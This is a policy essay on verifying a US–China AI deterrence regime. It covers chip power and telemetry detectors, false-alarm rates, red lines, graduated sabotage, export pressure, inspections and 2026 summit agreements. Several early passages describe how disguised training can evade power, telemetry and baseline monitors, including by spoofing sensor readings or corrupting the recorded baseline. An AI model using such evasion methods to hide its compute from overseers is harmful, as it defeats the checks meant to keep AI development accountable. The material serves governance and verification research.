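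Measuring individual chips gives clearer signals but needs much more access. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. Their detector could tell training, answering customers' requests and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy. Four ways of disguising training reduced its speed by 28% to 69%. The most successful hid small updates to a few parameters among customers' requests, and the detector caught only 48% to 88% of these cases, depending on the model. Adding a rule that detects the brief dip in power during each update raised this to at least 98%. Inspectors would have to install such probes and probably stay at the site.

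Chips also have built-in sensors for power, temperature and memory use. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used them to classify work on nine types of chip. Accuracy reached 98.2%, with false alarms in about 3% of cases, but fell to 43% against the most effective disguise. The chips' owner controls the software that reads the sensors and could send old readings in place of new ones. Preventing this would require chips with special hardware, which a rival state would be unlikely to install to help a government that was threatening it.

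Another approach is to record what permitted work looks like and flag everything else. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this on a single chip. The monitor detected all 188 bursts of training hidden among customers' requests, typically within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 100,000 chips would give about 11,000 false alarms an hour, although inspectors could ignore any that did not involve many chips at once. An operator could also corrupt the recording of permitted work. When Kimpson added 18 short stretches of training to the 340 stretches of permitted work that set the alarm threshold, the monitor missed one kind of disguised training entirely and gave no sign that anything was wrong.

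Network traffic is another clue to whether chips are being used for training, because chips that train a model together constantly share results, whereas chips that serve different customers exchange little data. But Scher and Thiergart warn that distributed training may make this method useless.

Cloud companies have records of how many chips each customer rents and for how long. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim and colleagues, 2024) suggests using these records to work out whether a customer could have trained a model above a given size, and looking more closely if so. In the example, anyone who rented 400,000 chips for 73 days could have reached 10^27 FLOP, including a company that used them only to answer users' questions. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) lists reliable classification from such records as an unsolved problem, partly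 because customers can divide a job among several accounts or cloud companies. A developer that owns its data centres has no outside provider to keep these records.

All these methods suit a regulator or a treaty inspector, who has a right to be at the site. A state acting alone would have to break into its rival's systems to get the same data.

### Arnold's four problems

In an AI Frontiers commentary on MAIM's observability problem, Arnold gives four reasons why states will misjudge each other's progress. One is that they watch what they can count, mainly computing power, chips and data centres. Progress also comes from better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data, which are much harder to see.

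His example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that shocked financial markets in January 2025. DeepSeek developed it with far less money and infrastructure than leading American models had required. Senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. DeepSeek made R1 by post-training its earlier model V3, whose training took 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so a red line at 10^25 or 10^26 would have permitted it. This is good evidence against relying on computing totals. It is weaker evidence that China's progress is invisible, because DeepSeek had described V3's training in a public report a month earlier. American officials could have read that report, and may not have been paying attention.

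Arnold, like Abecassis, worries about speed. He cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's scenario of a "fast takeoff" lasting minutes, hours or days, which would leave nobody time to enforce a red line. Even the months that Hendrycks and Khoja expect might not be enough, since the example run took 73 days to reach a limit that nobody outside the company could locate.

Monitoring would also have to cover many laboratories. Arnold counts at least a dozen developing frontier models in the United States and several more in Europe. He thinks monitoring is easier for China, because American companies have lax security, while Chinese companies are harder to infiltrate even though they publish many of their models. If so, the United States would be less able to enforce the same line, and more likely to miss a violation or act on a guess.

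His last problem is that close observation requires espionage, and a spy who can measure a rival's progress can usually steal its methods as well. A government that catches the spy cannot tell whether the purpose was to measure or to steal. It has good reason to hide its work, and may spread false information to make its progress look slower. This is the hardest of the four problems to fix. Better sensors would help with the other three, but secretly installing them in a rival's data centre would make this one worse.

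### How many alarms would be true

Arnold describes two possible errors. The United States might overlook a new Chinese model design and do nothing. It might also see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a race to superintelligence and sabotage the effort. If forbidden runs were rare, even a good test would produce many false alarms.

Suppose, for illustration, that companies carry out 200 large training runs in a year and 2 of them are forbidden. An intelligence agency has a test that catches 90% of forbidden runs and wrongly flags 5% of the others. On average it will flag

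0.9 × 2 = 1.8 forbidden runs and 0.05 × 198 = 9.9 permitted ones.

Only 1.8 of the 11.7 alarms, or about 15%, would be true. A minister who heard that the test catches 90% of violations might assume that an alarm is 90% likely to be right. For that to be true, the agency would have to cut its false alarms by a factor of 50.

| Share of permitted runs wrongly flagged | False alarms a year | True alarms a year | Share of alarms that are true |
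|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.9 | 1.8 | 15% |
| 3% | 5.9 | 1.8 | 23% |
| 1% | 2.0 | 1.8 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 0.2 | 1.8 | 90% |

Rahman and Tajdari used sensors inside the chips to detect only whether a chip was training, and they still had false alarms in about 3% of cases. A foreign agency trying to tell forbidden training from permitted training would have worse data and a harder task.

The agency could retest every run that the first test flagged. If the second test had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, 77% of the runs that failed both would in fact be forbidden. But the mistakes may well have the same cause. An agency that overestimates how many of a site's chips are training will do so in both tests. American analysts made a similar error when they misjudged the rock under Semipalatinsk and repeatedly overestimated the size of Soviet nuclear explosions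 there.

A company deciding on a single run would still see a large difference between a 90% chance of attack and a 5% chance. Its government has to consider all the country's runs together. If 100 of the permitted runs took place there each year and the deterring state attacked after every alarm, about five attacks a year would hit projects that had respected the line. The chance of a year without such an attack would be about 0.6%. The government would probably conclude that its rival was attacking the whole industry and that restraint offered no protection. The deterring state could avoid this by waiting for stronger evidence, but in the example run the strongest evidence comes at release, when the model already exists.

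## Ambiguous thresholds, graduated responses and inspection

Every threshold examined so far is either arbitrary or hard to check from abroad. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence does not need a precise threshold. In their view, deterrence works by changing what a rival thinks it is risking. A government can do this by stating a red line in advance, by leaving the line vague on purpose, or by repeatedly telling its rival which developments would alarm it.

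### Leaving the line vague

The main example is cyberattacks. American generals have indicated that the United States might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on its infrastructure. They have not said how destructive the attack would have to be, and no rival has brought down the American power grid.

Nothing visible happens when a training run passes a dangerous point, and even the developer may not know, whereas everyone notices a blackout and the only doubts are about who caused it and whether the damage justifies retaliation. The power grid's survival is also weak evidence that threatening retaliation works, because a rival would gain little from a blackout in peacetime, while AI companies earn money from each improvement to their models.

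The vague threat has been less effective against steps that cause no visible harm. In February 2024 American security agencies warned that hackers working for the Chinese state had gained access to the networks of energy, water and transport companies, apparently to be able to disrupt their services in a future conflict. The threat may have prevented an attack on the grid, but it did not prevent preparations for one, and training a dangerous model is more like preparing an attack than carrying one out.

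Hendrycks and Khoja also point to the law, where terms such as "reasonable" constrain people without an exact definition. They consider tax law fragile because it avoids such terms. This overstates the difference, since American companies may deduct only "ordinary and necessary" expenses and a "reasonable" allowance for salaries. Still, they have a point about exact rules, which make it easy for people to go right up to the limit. A developer that must stay below 10^26 FLOP can plan a run of 9.9 × 10^25. If the rule were only to avoid dangerous runs, the developer would have to leave a margin.

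"Reasonable" works as a legal standard because a neutral judge decides what it means after the event, using the evidence. Drivers have learned what reasonable care requires from many such decisions. No court settles disputes between the United States and China about AI training, so the deterring state would judge its own complaint and might punish the other with a cyberattack.

Vagueness can make a rival stop earlier than an announced line would. Suppose a rival can take ten steps, each worth 6 to it. One of them crosses a line and brings a penalty of 40, but the rival doesn't know which and considers each equally likely. The first step has a 1 in 10 chance of bringing the penalty, so the expected penalty is 4 and the rival takes the step. Every step that goes unpunished makes the next one riskier. By the fifth, the chance is 1 in 6 and the expected penalty is 6.7, which is more than the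 step is worth, so the rival stops after four. If the deterring state had announced a line at the eighth step, the rival would have taken seven.

Those four steps carried a 40% chance of a penalty, though, which an announced line would have avoided. The threat also works only if the rival believes it. A rival that suspects a bluff becomes more suspicious after each unpunished step and goes further.

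| Chance, in the rival's view, that the threat is real | Steps it takes | Chance, in its view, that it will suffer the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 | 40% |
| 80% | 6 | 48% |
| 50% | 10 | 50% |

A vague line gives the rival more reason to suspect a bluff. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling observes that nobody thought Churchill had redone his calculations before promising to fight on the beaches, whereas declaring war over Poland was a matter of policy. He adds that nations sometimes bluff, and sometimes make sincere threats and then change their minds. A threat over another country's training run resembles the commitment to Poland, because a government could decide at the last moment that the run was not worth a war. If the line is vague, that government can say the rival never reached it.

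Research on conventional deterrence also favours clarity. NSI's *What Deters and Why* (2018), a summary of a talk by the RAND political scientist Michael Mazarr, lists 12 variables that govern whether deterrence succeeds, some of which concern how clearly the defender states what it wants to prevent and how it will respond. The World Economic Forum's *The keys to preventing conflict between countries* (2018) warns that an adversary may misperceive a half-hearted commitment. According to the same article, large-scale aggression comes more often from fear than from opportunism. A government racing to superintelligence because it feared its rival would not be looking for gaps to exploit, and a vague threat might frighten it into going faster.

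A government can state a red line clearly without specifying how it would respond to a violation. In 1962, Kennedy ruled out offensive missiles in Cuba but said only that "the gravest issues would arise" if the Soviets sent them. Ambiguity about the response is useful, but only if the government has drawn a line.

Hendrycks and Khoja partly accept this. They would start with an ambiguous line, which the two governments would gradually clarify through detailed talks. If talks fail, they expect early, limited attacks to show the rival that it has crossed a line.

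### Penalties in small steps

Graduated responses counter salami tactics by attaching a small penalty to each step, so the deterring state never has to determine which step is decisive.

A single penalty of 40 at a hidden line let the rival that gains 6 from each step take at least four steps. Suppose the deterring state instead tries to impose a penalty of 10 after every step and succeeds four times in five. The rival then loses 8 per step on average, more than the 6 it gains, so it has no reason to take even the first step. This holds wherever the dangerous point lies, even if no one can find it.

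Hendrycks and Khoja see a benefit even if the rival carries on, because it would have to protect its data centres with money and time it could have spent on research.

The small penalties may be too small to deter the rival. Abecassis points out in MIRI's essay on MAIM that developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice tampering and restore the last good copy. He notes that even Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have hit. If the rival loses 3 to sabotage after each step instead of 10, it continues.

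The rival may also fail to understand what the penalty is for. Large training runs often break down without sabotage. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its largest Llama 3 model, or nearly eight a day, mostly from faulty hardware. If a saboteur had caused one more, Meta would have learned nothing from it. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not depend on the victim knowing who attacked it, because the risk of sabotage is itself a deterrent. That is true of a general threat against AI projects, but for a graduated penalty to work, the rival has to know which of its steps the deterring state objects to. The deterring state could solve this by explaining through a private channel, but it would then be admitting to a cyberattack.

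An intrusion may also look worse than it is. A victim that finds hackers in a site's cooling system may respond as though they meant to destroy the site, even if they only wanted to slow its work for a day.

Hendrycks and Khoja write that a rival that protects its projects against sabotage and refuses to negotiate or open them to scrutiny would give other states "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions. The refusal to negotiate may be informative, but the protection is weak evidence, since almost any company would strengthen its defences after an attack. Suppose the deterring state thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival is seeking dominance. If 95% of rivals seeking dominance would protect their projects, and so would 80% of other rivals, seeing the protection raises the estimate only to 23%.

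The last danger is that both sides get used to sabotage. In the war games that Abecassis described, it became routine and both countries kept developing AI, only more slowly. Once the chance of a penalty for restraint (q in the first section) has risen to equal the chance of a penalty for crossing the line (p), the threat of sabotage no longer deters either side from crossing the line.

Routine sabotage would not help the country that is behind. Suppose the leader needs 24 months to reach some milestone and the follower needs 30. If sabotage wastes a fifth of the effort on both sides, they need 30 and 37.5 months, and the lead grows from 6 months to 7.5. Sabotage works as a penalty only if it ends when the rival stops the conduct being punished, and the rival notices that it has ended.

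### Trade pressure

Trade penalties are easier to adjust and withdraw than sabotage. In October 2026, after the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had called for slower AI development, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argued in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be prepared to threaten "throttling" to bring about a mutual deal.

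The most obvious thing for Washington to restrict is China's supply of advanced chips. Both governments can see an export restriction, so China knows it is being penalised. Washington can vary the number and quality of chips it allows, and it can lift the restriction if China complies. It does not have to find the offending training run, because the restriction affects the whole industry.

A ban on new chips is a slow penalty, however. A company that already owns its cluster can finish a 100-day training run before the ban makes any difference. The ban affects the company's plans for the next year, so it suits an agreement about the general pace of development better than a red line around a particular model.

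For the threat to work, China must also get chips if it complies. The United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China, though it has licensed some, such as Nvidia's H200. President Trump said on 20 November that he wanted only "older chips" sold to China and could accept selling none, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook* recommends prohibiting all sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to Chinese companies. Such a ban might preserve the American lead, but it would end the threat, because China would have no more chips to lose by racing or to gain by holding back.

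Trump also remarked that if the United States does not sell chips to China, the Chinese will make their own. Withholding chips would then give the United States less leverage over time, as implied by Epoch AI's projection that Nvidia's lead over Huawei in high-bandwidth memory will shrink.

China can also apply economic pressure, because it processes most of the world's rare earths, metals used in powerful magnets and much electronic equipment. It restricted exports of several of them in 2025 during a dispute over American tariffs. Slower AI development would restrain American companies most, because they lead the field, and China could use rare earths to press the United States to keep to the slower pace. Each government could then punish the other without attacking data centres, though this would hurt both economies.

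### What inspectors could check

Access to a rival's sites would correct many of the errors described in the previous section, where an intelligence agency's test produced 11.7 alarms a year and only about 15% were true. Suppose inspectors visit after each alarm, about a dozen times a year, and that a visit confirms 95% of forbidden runs and wrongly condemns 1% of permitted ones. In an average year they would confirm 1.7 forbidden runs and wrongly condemn 0.1 permitted ones, so about 95% of their findings would be correct.

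Inspection usually starts with a declaration, in which a developer states which chips and sites it owns and which large training runs it plans. China already requires AI models to be registered and tested, under what the Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes as the world's most extensive and detailed AI regulations. California and the European Union also require disclosures. These go to domestic regulators or the public, and a developer could leave things out. A declaration is still useful to a deterring state because it gives inspectors a claim to test. If they find an undeclared cluster, the developer has broken a rule, whatever it was using the cluster for.

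Inspectors can count chips by comparing serial numbers at a site with sales records. They could also estimate where some chips are. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server measures the round-trip delay. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 4 milliseconds comes from a chip at most 400 km away. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by adding delay, but cannot make it seem nearer unless somebody extracts the key. Nvidia has built optional location software, and American Compass wants the United States to require location checks for controlled chips. Counts and locations would show whether a site exceeds a limit on cluster size, but not what its chips are doing.

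On-site visits could reveal much more. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that inspectors work alongside a company's staff, question them and examine the hardware. Inspectors could also direct the company's own AI agents, or trusted outside ones, to search its records for possible violations. An unapproved training run would then be very hard to hide at a declared site, but inspectors would not see one at an undeclared site. The search also depends on complete records, and a flaw in OpenAI's monitoring could have concealed hundreds of its agents' actions.

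Records and interviews are the only means on this list that bear on intelligence recursion. Inspectors could find out who proposes experiments, who reviews the code and how often a person rejects what the agents suggest. They would still have to decide how much supervision is enough, but both sides could see the facts they were arguing about.

Enforcing a limit on training compute requires counting the operations that chips perform, and monitoring built into the chips could do this. Because a chip's owner controls the software that reports the count, governments would need tamper-resistant hardware, which the millions of chips already in use lack.

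Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of watching every one. If a forbidden run occupies 1% of the registered chips, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them, since 1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95. For a run on 0.1% of the chips, inspectors would need to sample about 3,000. The required sample size hardly depends on the total number of chips. Each chip would have to keep signed snapshots of its work, because otherwise inspectors would see only what was running on the day of the inspection.

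The inspectors would then repeat a short stretch of the declared training and check that it produces the parameters the developer recorded. Two chips doing the same calculation can give slightly different answers if they add numbers in a different order, so the check needs a tolerance, which a cheating developer might exploit. The developer will not give its parameters to a rival, so the repeat would have to take place on a sealed computer that both sides trust. The United States and China have no such machine.

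| Method | What it could reveal | Does it exist now? | Thresholds it would help to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | What a developer admits to owning and planning | Yes, but for domestic regulators or the public | None alone |
| Chip counts and location checks | Number and whereabouts of chips | Partly: sales records, satellite estimates and optional software | Cluster size |
| On-site visits | How chips are connected, which runs the company has logged, who directs its research | Not between the United States and China | Cluster size, training compute, and intelligence recursion with some judgement |
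| Monitoring built into chips | How much each chip computes, and probably whether it is training | In experiments | Training compute |
| Sampling of workloads | Whether the work done matches the declaration | No | Training compute, including runs spread over several declared sites |

None of these methods measures what a model can do. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, contrast AI with nuclear arms control, in which independent experts check physical measurements against objective standards. For example, the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but permitted the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. The two missiles had different warhead arrangements and gave off different patterns of neutrons, which inspectors could measure without much disruption. A model's dangerous abilities produce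 no comparable physical signal. Researchers have begun to study how models work by examining the calculations inside them, but Fujimoto and Benz think these methods are too immature to provide evidence that all experts would accept.

Their objection applies much more to capability milestones than to limits on hardware, since chips and electricity are physical too. But even physical inspection methods need work. In *Import AI 473*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) summarises a RAND strategy paper that recommends spending money now on technology to verify possible agreements and on ways to see how much computing power other countries have. He compares present American policy to making a car faster while spending nothing on seatbelts, headlights or brakes.

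### Whether threats can win inspections

Inspections need the rival's consent, and under MAIM the threat of sabotage is meant to secure it. Abecassis objected that this is circular, because a state needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

Abecassis sees one solution: threatening things with no clear connection to dangerous AI, such as harmless AI projects or assets outside AI. The deterring state would then be punishing the refusal to be transparent, which it can observe. He thinks this seems unprecedented, expects states to resist such blackmail, and warns that information obtained by coercion would need very careful checking.

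Iraq is the nearest precedent, and a discouraging one. The United States and Britain bombed it in December 1998 after United Nations inspectors reported that it was not cooperating. In 2003 they invaded, partly on the claim that Iraq had failed to account for its banned weapons, but they found no stockpiles. Iraq's refusal of inspectors was visible, but it was a poor guide to what weapons Iraq had.

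Hendrycks and Khoja do not directly answer the charge of circularity, but their account of how deterrence develops contains a reply. States begin with what they can do alone, spying and preparing sabotage, and the resulting fear gives both sides a reason to accept inspections later. Without that fear, they argue, states will not hurry to build ways of verifying each other's conduct. They add that a wary rival would be unlikely to accept a voluntary halt without a way to detect and stop violations.

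This answers the objection if spies and satellites can already check the first line. A government could threaten a very large cluster, offer to leave it alone in return for inspections, and use what it learned to agree on finer limits. The objection still holds for the line that Hendrycks and Khoja prefer, intelligence recursion. That is a way of working inside a company, so outsiders would need inspectors in place before they could tell whether the line had been crossed.

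Even then, the deterring state would be asking its rival to do something, which is harder than asking it to refrain. The rival would also give away information that could help an attacker, as Iran's government complains it did. Reciprocity might help. In the RAND paper's version of deterrence, the United States halts its own frontier development above defined thresholds and uses every means to prevent foreign projects, including destroying them if necessary. A government that had stopped could invite inspectors to its own sites first, which would make its demand look less like an attempt to win the race.

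### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments are talking, but not yet about thresholds for training or computing. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, published before the Beijing summit of May 2026, a former State Department specialist on arms control with Russia supported discussions but doubted that China was willing to make and keep robust AI safety commitments. The Carnegie Endowment is more hopeful because China has regulated AI extensively at home without dramatically slowing innovation. Neither view shows whether Beijing would admit foreign inspectors, since a government can regulate its own companies strictly and still refuse them.

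Before the Washington summit in September, the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, urged the American and Chinese governments to use it to gain time, which it said efforts to control AI needed more than chips, energy or money. But Trump said of the technology, "I want to leave it exactly where it is," and added that this was China's position too, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Officials held a dialogue on AI that month. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, calls it the countries' first, although American and Chinese officials had met in Geneva to discuss AI risks in May 2024.

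At the summit, Trump and Xi agreed to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). They also agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, not the far more capable systems that worry MAIM's proponents.

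On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he wanted the US-China AI dialogue to prevent misunderstandings and expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Exchanging methods is easier than exchanging results, but it would help the two governments apply any capability milestone, since they will disagree about what a model can do if they use different tests.

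After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. According to Xinhua, China's state news agency, Xi said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). No written statement from the talks includes the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Biden and Xi had reached a narrower understanding in November 2024, that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

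The leaders chose the type of limit on human control that Schelling recommended, one based on a difference in kind rather than a number. Outsiders would struggle to check compliance, because a missile launched on a machine's recommendation looks the same whether or not an officer approved it.

The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Trump told reporters that AI might be "too super" and that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails". KJZZ notes that he did not say what they would contain, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. The announcement was a change from September, but Trump has also said he opposes any "globalist regulation" of the technology. "Joint guardrails" could mean anything from shared testing methods to a limit on training.

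The alert channel will need a threshold sooner than the guardrails will, because officials have to know which incidents to report. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. A definition of a serious incident would be far easier to agree on than a limit on training, because neither side would have to give anything up. An agreed definition could also reduce the dangers of graduated sabotage, because a government whose cluster had failed could ask about the failure before blaming its rival. The leaders are expected to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
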